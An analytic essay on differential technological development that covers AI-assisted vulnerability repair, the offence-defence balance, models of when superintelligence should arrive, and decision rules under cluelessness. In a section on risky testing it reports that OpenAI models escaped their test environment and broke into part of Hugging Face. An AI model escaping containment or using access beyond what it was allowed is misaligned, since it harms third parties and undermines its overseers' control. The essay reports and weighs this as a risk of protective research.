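Uncertainty about the repair rate matters more than uncertainty about the head start. Raising the rate from 6 to 13 per cent achieves more in four months than adding three months at the lower rate would. If open-source repair is anywhere near as slow as the ledger implies, a longer head start is almost worthless. A planner should therefore probably fund maintainers before trying to estimate exactly when attackers will catch up. Patch the Planet may also be close to the best case, since it pays experts to write the patches and works with projects that agreed to take part. Even when a project accepts a patch, users aren't protected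 until they install it.

Defenders also start at different times. If attackers catch up with Mythos Preview four to seven months after April, that will be between August and November. An organisation that joined in June would have a head start of two to five months, and one that joined in October would have at most one month. The head start is longest for the large companies that Anthropic invited first, which are probably also the best at repairing their own software.

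AISI's range may be too short for Mythos Preview. AISI observed unusually large jumps in ability with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April, and warned that its finding doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match them. In August, British and American testers found that Kimi K3, a newer and stronger open-weight model, was still far behind the leading American models at developing attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If Mythos Preview is typical of those leading models, its head start has lasted more than four months. In June, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

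Early access gives defenders useful time under all of these estimates, so the decision to grant it didn't depend on which one is right. Anthropic does need a forecast to decide when to make such a model available to everyone. If it releases the model too early, attackers can use it against unrepaired software. If it waits until attackers have an equivalent, defenders outside the programme will have had no head start.

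### When two people find the same flaw

A head start helps only if attackers would otherwise have found the flaws that defenders repair. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and defenders repair 100 of them. If attackers later find ten of the original flaws at random, about nine will still be unrepaired. If both sides find the easy flaws first, defenders may already have repaired all ten. AI could increase the overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find, because both sides use similar models.

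Anthropic says that different people are increasingly finding the same flaws, which helps its strategy but makes flaws harder to keep secret. Researchers who discover a flaw usually tell the software's maintainers privately and wait until a deadline to publish it, so that the maintainers have time to write a patch. Anthropic has allowed 90 days, but it will allow 30 for serious flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). The company reasons that a flaw is now unlikely to stay secret for months, and that AI now helps maintainers write patches faster.

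The shorter deadline could backfire if maintainers can't keep up. The PHP repair took 71 days, so a strict 30-day rule would have exposed the flaw about six weeks before the patch was ready. Anthropic plans to agree to longer timetables for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update, and to keep sending patches with its reports where it can. But it has also told maintainers whose serious reports are already past the old 90-day deadline that they have 30 more days. Whether this reduces harm depends on how many of them were slow for lack of pressure rather than lack of time.

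### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

The offence–defence balance is the relative cost of attacking and defending. It favours attackers if they can overcome extra protection for less than the protection costs, as country B could when it answered a shield with more missiles. According to ChainCatcher's summary, Buterin thinks the darkest periods of history tend to come when attackers have a large advantage. Defensive acceleration is meant to shift the balance towards defenders.

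Software attackers and defenders each have some lasting advantages. A developer can scan a program before releasing it, and one patch can protect every copy. But the developer has to make sure the patch doesn't break anything and then wait for users to install it. An attacker doesn't have to do either, and may need only one flaw.

This last advantage means that repairing most flaws may not prevent most attacks. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, any one of which is enough for a break-in, and an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of finding each. The attacker's chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent. If defenders repair 68 of the flaws, that chance falls to 28 per cent. Now suppose a better model raises the attacker's chance of finding each flaw to 5 per cent. The same repairs then reduce the chance of a break-in only from 99 to 81 per cent. To reduce it below 25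 per cent, defenders would have to leave no more than five flaws. Stronger attackers therefore make a partly repaired program much less safe, though real attackers usually face several layers of protection and often need more than one flaw.

Recent evidence suggests that AI has so far cut the cost of finding flaws much faster than the cost of repairing them. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that a search of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, cost 1.2 million dollars and produced patches for 948 potential flaws, or about 1,300 dollars each. An attacker with an equally good model could run a similar search for about the same price, without paying anyone to review patches. In the PHP case, researchers using AI took less than two weeks to show that attackers could use the flaw, and the repair took five times as long. Tom's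 Hardware points out that the flaw might have remained effectively harmless without AI.

The record of actual attacks is more reassuring. VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that it traced to Anthropic. It treats this as a reason to doubt the company's warnings, but the count would also be low if defenders had succeeded in repairing most of these flaws before anyone could use them. The count also can't include flaws that attackers found themselves and nobody else has noticed. The Vanguard USA reports mass attempts to exploit old PHP flaws and says AI made them possible.

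Whether AI helps defenders or attackers more probably depends on who maintains the software. The makers of browsers and cloud services can scan their code constantly and update most users within days, so AI may well give them an advantage. Volunteer projects and old hospital devices can't keep up in this way, so there the same models help attackers more. Anthropic expects a dangerous interim period and hopes for "a permanent advantage for defenders" after it. That is plausible for well-maintained software if developers don't introduce flaws faster than they remove them, but nothing that has happened in 2026 shows how long the interim will last.

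### When the tests themselves do harm

Before a company can decide which models to restrict, it has to test how well they can carry out cyberattacks. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a large online repository of AI models and code. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6-Cyber was not among them. It has since run its attack tests in more secure environments with closer monitoring, and it trained GPT-6 Cyber partly on a simulation of the incident.

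In the exposure-gap model, this is a harmful side effect of protective work. One incident of this size probably doesn't outweigh thousands of repairs. But the models that need the most careful testing are also the ones most likely to escape, so a planner can't assume the harm will stay at this level as models improve.

After this incident, OpenAI named the defenders' head start the "Defender's Window" and stressed how narrow it is. The break-in supported this warning, and was also a sign that the danger can begin inside the company trying to prevent it.

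### Must defence succeed everywhere?

Software security is only one of the areas in which AI could help attackers, and Barnett and Scher (2025) object in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that defensive acceleration would have to work in all of them. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. They accept that defensive technology might arrive in time and be good enough, but think relying on this would be reckless. They argue that defence can't stay ahead of attack "across all relevant domains", and that biological weapons in particular look much easier to build than to defend against. Vaccines take time to make and have to reach each person separately, so they can't be deployed as quickly as a software patch, which can reach a billion computers overnight.

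Partial protection still lowers the risk. Suppose AI gives attackers three independent ways to cause a catastrophe, each with a 10 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 27 per cent. Completely securing the world's software would remove one of the three and reduce that chance to 19 per cent, which is well worth doing.

This calculation assumes that attackers don't switch methods. A group that wants to kill as many people as possible, and can choose among the three methods, will choose the least protected one, so closing off one of the others achieves little. But most people who attack computers want money or information, which a pandemic wouldn't give them. Better software security should therefore prevent a lot of theft, spying and disruption, but do much less to stop the few groups that would use any weapon available.

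Barnett and Scher are mainly concerned with human extinction, for which those few groups matter most. Their objection is a strong argument against defensive acceleration as a complete plan, but a weak one against repairing software. They also point out that the plan depends on alignment being fairly easy, since AI systems with bad aims could be dangerous even if no human attacker used them.

They suggest that strong controls on the supply chains for potentially dangerous technologies could make defensive acceleration more workable. For biological weapons, this might mean restricting who can buy the materials needed to make a virus. Such controls would give defenders more time where attackers have the advantage, but would also restore the half of DTD that defensive acceleration largely leaves out and need much more government involvement than Buterin's decentralised version was meant to require.

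## Whether advanced AI should come sooner or later

Anyone who applies DTD to AI has to decide where AI belongs in the order of development. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best human minds in almost every field, could be the most dangerous technology people ever build, but also their best protection against the others. Bostrom has leaned toward sooner at some times and later at others, and his reasons show what the choice depends on.

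### How superintelligence moved down the list

*Existential Risks* introduced DTD in 2002 and included superintelligence among the technologies to develop sooner. Bostrom compared it mainly with nanotechnology, which might one day let people build self-copying machines that destroy the natural environment. A superintelligence could speed up the design of defences against such machines, which would shorten the exposure gap. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, except perhaps by helping people copy human minds into computers, which some might prefer as a route to superintelligence. Bostrom didn't treat the dangers of superintelligence as a reason to wait, because people would have to face them at some point anyway.

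*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) considers whether nanotechnology or superintelligence should come first. If nanotechnology comes first, people face its risk and then, if they survive, the risk from superintelligence. If superintelligence comes first, they may face only the risk from superintelligence. Bostrom concluded that building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible" would minimise the overall risk.

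Suppose superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and the other new technologies together carry 8 per cent. If the others come first, the total risk is 1 − 0.92 × 0.90, or 17.2 per cent. If superintelligence comes first and then removes the other dangers, the total is 10 per cent. But this assumes that superintelligence is equally risky whenever it arrives. If arriving first leaves so little time to prepare that its risk rises above 17.2 per cent, it is safer for the other technologies to come first.

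Bostrom gave this problem more weight in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to a 2020 blog summary of the book, he still expected superintelligence to remove nearly all the risk from asteroids and natural pandemics, but he considered those risks comparatively small over the relevant period. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group guide, says he judged the danger of waiting without AI to be low compared with the danger from AI itself. He therefore thought fast progress in computer hardware was broadly undesirable. Most people who apply DTD to AI now agree with Sandberg that safety methods should come first.

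Bostrom seems to have changed his mind more about what people could do before superintelligence arrives than about what superintelligence could do. Waiting leaves time for other disasters to happen first. That risk may be worth taking if research can make superintelligence less dangerous, but otherwise waiting gains nothing.

### Step risk and state risk

A planner has to compare two kinds of risk, which the 2014 book calls step risks and state risks. People face a step risk once, when a technology arrives. They face a state risk, such as the risk of nuclear war, in every year they remain in a vulnerable condition. Delaying superintelligence by a year may reduce its step risk, but it adds another year of state risk.

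Suppose superintelligence would carry a 20 per cent step risk this year, and would end all other dangers if it went well. Those other dangers cost 0.1 percentage points a year. If a year's delay reduces the step risk by 1 point, to 19 per cent, the total risk falls from 20 to about 19.1 per cent. If the delay reduces it by only 0.05 points, the total rises slightly, to 20.03 per cent. In general, delay reduces total risk when

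yearly cut in step risk > yearly state risk × (1 − step risk)

The last factor is included because superintelligence removes the other dangers only if it goes well. As a result, the more dangerous AI is, the less safety progress a planner needs to justify waiting. If the step risk is 20 per cent, a year's delay must cut it by more than 0.08 percentage points to be worthwhile; at 60 per cent, the threshold falls to 0.04 points.

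The direction of each effect is clear in this example. Safety research reduces the danger from AI, and waiting exposes people to other dangers. But the planner can't tell which order is safer without comparing two rates, and nobody has measured either. The third premise of the argument for DTD, that knowing the direction of each effect is enough, therefore fails for the technology to which people most want to apply DTD.

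*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) explores a similar trade-off. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, though he calls any such estimate very speculative. He also points out that selfish people who want to survive should accept bigger gambles than humanity as a whole should, so safety methods that make AI somewhat safer could perversely persuade them to launch it sooner.

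### Guesses at the two rates

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He also guessed that solving the alignment problem would take about 50 years of steady progress, so each year of delay would reduce the risk by about 1 percentage point.

For the other dangers, McAleese used estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage each have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in a century. All natural risks together have about a 1 in 10,000 chance, and asteroids only 1 in a million. These state risks add up to about 0.003 percentage points a year, about 300 times smaller than the gain from a year of alignment research. McAleese says that if nothing else threatened humanity,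 it could wait 1,000 years for superintelligence without accumulating much state risk.

But other new technologies also bring step risks. Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 this century and gave similar figures for unidentified dangers. McAleese adds these risks up to about 8 per cent, close to Ord's 10 per cent for AI. If spread evenly over the century, they come to about 0.08 percentage points a year, close to the 0.1 in the example.

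A year's delay then gains about 12 times what it loses. McAleese argues that his guesses only need to be right to within a factor of ten, because existential risks differ so much in size. That is reasonable for a 300-fold gap, but when the gap is 12-fold, a tenfold error in the 1-point guess would remove nearly all the advantage of waiting. The assumption that risk is spread evenly over time is also doubtful, since a cheap way to make engineered viruses could concentrate most of the risk in a few years.

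McAleese himself would prefer to slow down all the dangerous technologies together, so that delaying AI doesn't leave people facing the others without its help. He admits this may require more cooperation than governments can manage. He also thinks a delay could backfire if computer hardware kept improving. He expects large companies or governments to be the first able to afford to build a superintelligence, but as hardware gets cheaper, many small groups might be able to afford one too.

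### Speeding up everything

Some economists and philosophers have asked whether faster progress in general makes catastrophe more or less likely. Nick Beckstead examined this question for scientific progress in 2015. The distinction between step and state risks gives a first answer. If all technologies, including protective ones, arrive 20 per cent sooner, their order doesn't change and people face the same step risks, but they spend fewer years exposed to state risks. With a state risk of 0.1 percentage points a year, shortening a 50-year path to 40 years lowers the total risk by about 1 percentage point.

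But laws, treaties and habits of cooperation don't necessarily improve faster when science does. If having ten fewer years to develop them raises the step risks by more than 1 point in total, general acceleration does harm. As with research that spills over into capability, the planner has to know which kinds of protection keep pace with science.

Leopold Aschenbrenner modelled this problem in 2020 and later developed the model with the economist Philip Trammell. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) summarises the 2020 version. In this model, larger economies face a greater risk of catastrophe each year, other things being equal. But as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them while survival matters as much as before, so they devote more of their resources to safety. Humanity may now be in a period when it is able to build terrible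 weapons before it is rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth would make each year of this period more dangerous but could end it sooner.

Suppose people face a 1 per cent risk every year for 100 years before they are rich enough to be safe. Their chance of surviving is 0.99^100, or 37 per cent. If faster growth cuts the period to 50 years and raises the risk to 1.5 per cent a year, the chance improves to 47 per cent. If it raises the risk to 2.5 per cent a year, the chance falls to 28 per cent. Halving the period therefore helps only if the yearly risk stays below 1.99 per cent, just under double the original risk.

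This is the best economic argument for speed, but it depends on rich societies choosing safety. Clancy cites some evidence that they do, including the growing share of research spending that goes to health and the rising cost of complying with safety and environmental rules. But a society may not have time to make this choice if the main danger is a single step, such as the launch of a superintelligence, and growth brings that step forward.

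Clancy's model compares the past benefits of science, in income and health, with forecasts of the harm from engineered viruses. He leaves out the risk from AI, partly because companies outside academia drive its progress. If faster science could never end civilisation, its benefits would outweigh its harms as long as the new dangers killed fewer than about 0.15 per cent of people each year, or about 12 million at today's population. The forecasts he uses are well below this figure. They come from a tournament in which about 170 superforecasters and subject experts debated long-term risks.

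The risk of extinction makes the answer much less certain. The experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of the model, if the experts are right and the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present human welfare, people should not speed up science. If the superforecasters are right, speeding it up is worthwhile unless the future is worth vastly more than that. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. But two people who trusted the experts could still disagree about whether to speed up science, because they value future generations differently.

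Clancy also considers an objection to DTD from the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". Von Neumann thought that keeping military science secret worked for perhaps five years. Clancy replies that a few years could be very valuable if AI is about to transform society. For instance, they could give AI time to help develop defences against engineered viruses before terrorists learn to make them.

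### Bostrom's case for speed in 2026

Bostrom (2026) returns to the question in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, from the standpoint of people alive now. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he supposes that superintelligence, if it went well, could stop ageing and cure most diseases.

In his simplest model, people have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, which is how long they would live if they always had a healthy 20-year-old's chance of dying. If the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, launching raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 per cent. This result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years only to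 60, the limit would be 33 per cent.

He then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage of its current level each year. The best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln(p × (m + r) / (m − n))

where p is the risk today, r is the rate at which it falls, m is the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence (1/40) and n is the chance with it (1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, people should launch at once. For a risk of 50 per cent today, it gives these results.

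| Fall in the risk each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Both very slow and very fast progress in safety research favour an early launch. When research hardly reduces the risk, people die during the wait for almost no gain in safety. Fast research delivers most of its benefit early, which leaves little reason to keep waiting. In this model, a planner who knows only that safety research helps can't tell whether to launch immediately or wait nearly a decade.

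Bostrom's more detailed models separate the time before a dangerous system exists from a possible pause between building it and using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks or months of such a pause, because researchers can then test the real system and use it in their work. He sums up what follows from this assumption as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": it can be worth reaching the pause sooner, and the best plan often includes a pause of some months or a few years.

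The advice to hurry is closer to Bostrom's 2003 position than to his book, but it would also help if safety research made its fastest progress before AI was widely used. The advice depends on that fast progress actually happening and on somebody being able to stop once the system exists. Bostrom acknowledges that intense competition drives the current pace and that the leading company is only a few months ahead. If a company can't pause, hurrying will have used up safer time without gaining the expected period of research.

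### Disagreements about values

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. Part of this dispute concerns facts, such as how quickly safety research progresses, but people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about timing.

McAleese guesses that the risk from AI is 50 per cent and falls by 1 point a year. On those guesses, a year's delay helps humanity's chance of survival far more than it hurts it. The result is different for a person alive today, using Bostrom's figures. The lower AI risk gains her 1 per cent of 1,400 years, or 14 years, and she gains another year by living through the wait. But she has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during that year, and half the time she would otherwise have gone on to live for 1,400 years, so she loses 17.5 years. Each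 year of delay therefore shortens her expected life by 2.5 years. Both calculations use the same forecasts of AI risk, but they differ because an ordinary death doesn't threaten humanity's survival, whereas it is the main danger of waiting for someone alive today.

Philosophers call the second standpoint person-affecting, because it counts only effects on people who exist. Bostrom used the opposite standpoint in a 2003 paper on delayed technology, which showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk. He explains in his preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that he had planned to analyse that opposite standpoint too, but left it for future work that might never happen. So the 2026 paper doesn't show that he has stopped caring about future generations.

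In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that people alive today care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They also want their children to be happy and don't want the world to end. Another critic thought it unreasonable to base a decision for all of society on a view indifferent to extinction. A defender replied that most people care mainly about their families and friends, and that falling birth rates and high carbon emissions suggest little concern for the distant future. Bostrom said he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, only that it may be part of a more plausible view.

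Kulveit's objection seems right, because a parent who would accept a 50 per cent risk to her own life might refuse the same risk to her child's. The paper considers concern for relatives but suggests it would roughly cancel out, since younger people may also want an early launch for their parents' sake. That addresses preferences about when relatives die, but not the wish for humanity to continue.

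People alive now also have conflicting interests. The old and the ill have less time to wait, while people who are young, healthy and comfortable have more to lose from an early launch. Bostrom finds that giving extra weight to people who are worse off generally favours an earlier date. Someone who thinks 1,400 years of life would be much less than 35 times as good as 40 should be more cautious. Bostrom also cites a 2024 finding by the economist Charles Jones that the risk worth taking for faster growth depends strongly on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer. That risk is much larger if AI also helps people live longer.

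Better safety research might narrow the factual disagreement, but it wouldn't settle the disagreement over how much future generations count. Progress against ageing without superintelligence could make that disagreement matter less in practice, because people who expected to live longer would lose less by waiting.

### Proposals to set the pace

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, whose example Gan used for his main scenario, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project's researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence permanently, but think slower research would give the world time to prepare.

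If launching advanced AI now carries a 50 per cent risk, and other dangers reduce humanity's chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points a year, a 14-year delay improves that chance as long as the risk from AI falls below about 49.3 per cent. For the delay to benefit an average person alive today, the risk has to fall below about 30 per cent, using Bostrom's life expectancies. A supporter of the proposal who cares about humanity's long-term survival can therefore be very unsure how well safety research will go, while one who cares only about people alive now has to expect it to go quite well.

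In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*). Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same.

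Others reject a general slowdown. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry doesn't need one, although Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* that President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. Either man could hold his position without believing that AI is safe, because even someone who thinks AI is very dangerous may expect a slowdown to fail or make things worse.

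Bostrom lists many ways a pause in AI development could do harm. Development might move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military programmes. If hardware and methods kept improving during a pause, AI might advance explosively once the pause ended, before people had learned to live with weaker systems. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people less willing to pause later. One that required strict worldwide enforcement might never end, or might leave behind a dangerous system of control. He grants that calls for a pause could do some good even if they failed, for example by attracting money to safety research.

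Several of these objections depend on whether a slowdown would delay the danger at all. If one company stops and its rivals continue, superintelligence may arrive almost as soon as it otherwise would have, from a less careful company. Bostrom is more favourable to a short pause by the leading company, because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. If American and Chinese developers were level, he thinks both governments might agree to temporarily suspend large training runs and let inspectors check that their biggest computing centres were idle.

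Amodei's outside evaluators could be useful even to people who disagree about the best date. In one of Bostrom's models, nobody knows how dangerous the first system is, so people test it repeatedly and launch it sooner if it passes than if it fails. The chance of failing each test equals the system's risk of causing a catastrophe. If that risk stayed constant, a system with an 80 per cent risk would have a 0.03 per cent chance of passing five tests in a row, one with a 20 per cent risk a 33 per cent chance, and one with a 10 per cent risk a 59 per cent chance. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system without a forecast of when it will arrive, but they don't distinguish well between a 10 per cent risk and a 20 per cent one. They also reduce the danger only if companies will delay a system that fails.

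## Choosing when the direction of an effect is unknown

In the dispute over when advanced AI should arrive, each separate effect has a clear direction. Sometimes a planner doesn't know even the direction, because she has reasons to think a technology will protect people, reasons to think it will endanger them, and no agreed way to weigh one set against the other.

### A range instead of a probability

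Suppose backing a technology costs 1 and leads to either a benefit of 10 or a harm of 10. If the probability of benefit is p, the expected gain is 20p − 11, which is positive when p is above 0.55. Now suppose one specialist argues that p is 0.4, another argues that it is 0.8, and the planner has no grounds for preferring either figure or anything in between. Philosophers say that she has imprecise credences, meaning a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Her expected gain then ranges from −3 to 5, and whether she should back the technology depends on her decision rule.

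If she judges each option by its worst expected value, she leaves the technology alone, because the worst value is −3 for backing it and 0 for doing nothing. Under the maximality rule, she may choose any option unless some other option does better at every probability in the range. Doing nothing is better at 0.4 and backing the technology is better at 0.8, so she may do either. If she instead settles on a best guess of 0.6, the middle of the range, she expects to gain 1 and should go ahead. But a colleague who has read the same evidence and settled on 0.5 expects to lose 1, and neither can show that the other is wrong.

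Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, compares the first two rules and finds faults in both. Judging by the worst expectation means acting as if the most pessimistic estimate were correct, which a rational person may do but surely doesn't have to. It can also lead people to pay to avoid free information, a result Mogensen takes from Bradley and Steele. Suppose a planner holds a bet on a fair coin that gains 10 on heads and loses 8 on tails, so it is worth 1 on average. She also faces an unrelated yes-or-no question, and can say only that the chance of a yes is between 0.2 and 0.8. A friend who knows both results offers to tell her whether they match (heads with yes, or tails with no). If they match, heads is exactly as likely as yes, and if they don't, heads is exactly as likely as no. Either way, her chance of heads would then run from 0.2 to 0.8, so the bet's worst expectation would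 be −4.4 and she would give it up. Because the bet is worth 1 to her before she hears the answer, she would pay nearly 1 to stop her friend from telling her.

Maximality can be too permissive. Suppose the planner could also run the programme at half size, with half the benefit and half the harm, for a cost of 0.6. At every probability in the range, either the full programme or doing nothing is better than this. But neither is better across the whole range, so maximality permits her to choose the half-size programme. A stricter rule would permit only options that are best at some probability in the range. Mogensen objects that this rule forbids a common preference for known odds. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice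 is best only if there are fewer than 30 black balls, and the second only if there are more than 30.

Maximality also works badly for a series of decisions. Suppose a funder considers two projects in turn, and their results depend on the same unsettled question. The first gains 15 if the answer is no and loses 10 if it is yes, while the second does the reverse. Together they gain 5 for certain. If she knows only that the chance of a yes is between 0.2 and 0.8, each project's expected gain could be anywhere from −5 to 10. Maximality therefore allows her to refuse the first and then refuse the second, even though she gives up a certain gain by refusing both. Funders who assess grant applications one at a time could easily make this mistake.

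The ends of the range also matter a great deal, and they are often vague. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* points out that a slight shift in them can change the verdict of maximality. If the planner's range runs from 0.54 to 0.8, she may back the technology or not, but if it runs from 0.56 to 0.8, she must back it. The midpoint barely moves, from 0.67 to 0.68, which is an argument for deciding by the midpoint. That seems a sensible way to break a deadlock, though it gives the midpoint a significance it may not have.

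Any bonus, however small, would settle a choice between two exactly equal options, but it may not settle a deadlock of this kind. Adding a guaranteed benefit of 1 to the technology only moves its expected gain to between −2 and 6, so the planner still can't choose. The benefit would have to exceed 3 to make the whole range positive.

### Cluelessness

Some philosophers argue that almost every act puts people in this position, or a worse one, once they count all its effects. The argument comes from James Lenman's paper "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000). According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009), Lenman starts from acts that affect which people will exist. Such acts have huge effects that nobody can trace, and many apparently trivial acts lead to them. The consequences anyone can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the total. If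 the right act is the one with the best consequences, as consequentialism holds, people can hardly ever know whether they are acting rightly.

Mogensen gives the example of Johann Kühberger, who may have saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube when both were boys. The story comes from the priest who succeeded Kühberger in the German city of Passau. Less dramatic acts can have effects just as large. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves imagines stopping to help an old woman across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and when couples conceive, and so which children they have. Everything those children do is then partly a result of helping her.

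Greaves points out that the number of people affected grows with each generation, so we can't count on such effects fading over time. The good and bad effects don't cancel out either. If each effect adds or subtracts 1 at random, the total after 10,000 effects is typically about 80 away from zero, and that distance tends to grow as more effects follow.

Greaves nevertheless thinks this kind of ignorance is harmless, because people can choose by expected consequences. For every story in which helping the old woman leads to a murderous dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. The two stories deserve equal probabilities, so they cancel out in expectation even though the actual effects don't. She calls such cases simple cluelessness. Her answer relies on a version of the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there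 is no reason to favour any of them. Philosophers distrust that principle because it can contradict itself. For example, it gives a book drawn from a shelf a one-half chance of having a red cover if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but a much lower chance if each colour is a separate possibility. Greaves replies that the principle can fail in some cases and still hold where the possibilities are exact mirror images. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (*Proceedings of the Aristotelian Society*, 2019) argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

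The cases she calls complex cluelessness are more troubling. In these cases, people have some reasons to think that one act's unforeseen effects will tend to be better than another's, other reasons to think they will tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is paying for bed nets to prevent malaria. The nets save children's lives, which may increase the population, although parents may also respond by having fewer children. People also disagree about whether a larger population would be good. These considerations aren't symmetrical, so there is no reason to give them equal weight. Many proposed protective technologies raise the same problem. A method for keeping AI systems under control might prevent a disaster, or it might reassure a company enough to release a system it would otherwise have held back. The first possibility depends mainly on engineering and the second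 on how companies behave, so they don't simply cancel out.

Mogensen compares a charity that distributes bed nets, saving a young child's life for roughly $4,500 on a 2018 estimate, with one that grants wishes to seriously ill children for about $7,500 each. He concludes that somebody who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer the bed nets if long-term effects matter most, people can give those effects only a wide range of probabilities, and maximality is correct. A tiny change in the chance of human extinction could outweigh the lives saved, and nobody knows in which direction either donation would change it. Mogensen admits that he can't prove the range must be wide enough for this, and relies on the intuition that it is.

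Greaves and Mogensen are mostly concerned with outcomes that people can describe but can't weigh. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, adds outcomes that nobody has thought of. He argues that expected value is a poor guide when people can't even conceive of many of the futures that matter, and that their intuitions don't account for the missing ones precisely enough. If he is right, the planner has a bigger problem than a disputed value of p, because her benefit of 10 and harm of 10 cover only the outcomes on her list, and she can't say how far the true figures might differ.

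### Which premise fails

Cluelessness challenges the second premise of the argument for DTD, that people can sometimes tell the direction of a technology's effects in advance. If the premise covers effects on every risk and over all future time, Greaves's complex cases are direct counterexamples, and Mogensen and DiGiovanni would probably say that nearly every technology is such a case. But the premise survives if it covers only a named risk over a limited period. For example, people can judge that quantum-resistant codes make stored messages harder to read without knowing what the world will be like in the year 3000.

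But the narrow version of the premise doesn't support the whole argument. A planner who goes from "this technology reduces that risk" to "this technology should come first" has to assume that the effects she left out don't reverse her judgement. Greaves calls this assumption non-reversal, and it was false for CFCs.

How much this matters depends on the decision-maker's aims. A health ministry that wants fewer influenza deaths over the next 20 years has a problem that people can mostly solve with what they know. A foundation that wants to improve the whole future can't narrow its aim in the same way, and DTD's advocates have often shared that aim.

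### How far the replies succeed

The simplest reply extends Greaves's treatment of the old woman to every effect that nobody has thought of. If people have no idea what they are missing, they have no reason to think that it favours one side, so it should cancel out. This is persuasive for pure accidents but less so for technologies, because people know something about what they tend to miss. For example, a chemist who makes a gas that never breaks down has more reason to expect unpleasant surprises than pleasant ones. Such a reason breaks the symmetry, and often nobody can say how much weight it deserves.

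Others reply that near effects can still guide people. One response in the MIT handout is that a human life doesn't become less valuable because other lives are also at stake. Burch-Brown's *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) argues on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, so people can follow the pattern without tracing the consequences of each act. This fits DTD fairly well, since "build defences before weapons" is a pattern rather than a single prediction. However, the evidence for a pattern covers only effects that somebody has observed. And if the far effects range from −3 to 5, a near benefit of 1 doesn't settle the choice, for the same reason that a bonus of 1 didn't. In that case, near effects can justify an act to people who give them special weight, but they don't show that the act is best overall.

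Refusing to act is also a choice with unknown effects, so cluelessness is not an argument for caution. The planner who judged by the worst expectation rejected the technology because she scored doing nothing as exactly 0. If the expected value of doing nothing could instead be anywhere between −4 and 2, then by the same rule she should back the technology, because its worst expectation is only −3. People who argue that the burden of proof lies on new technology often assume that the present course is safe, which is part of what is in dispute.

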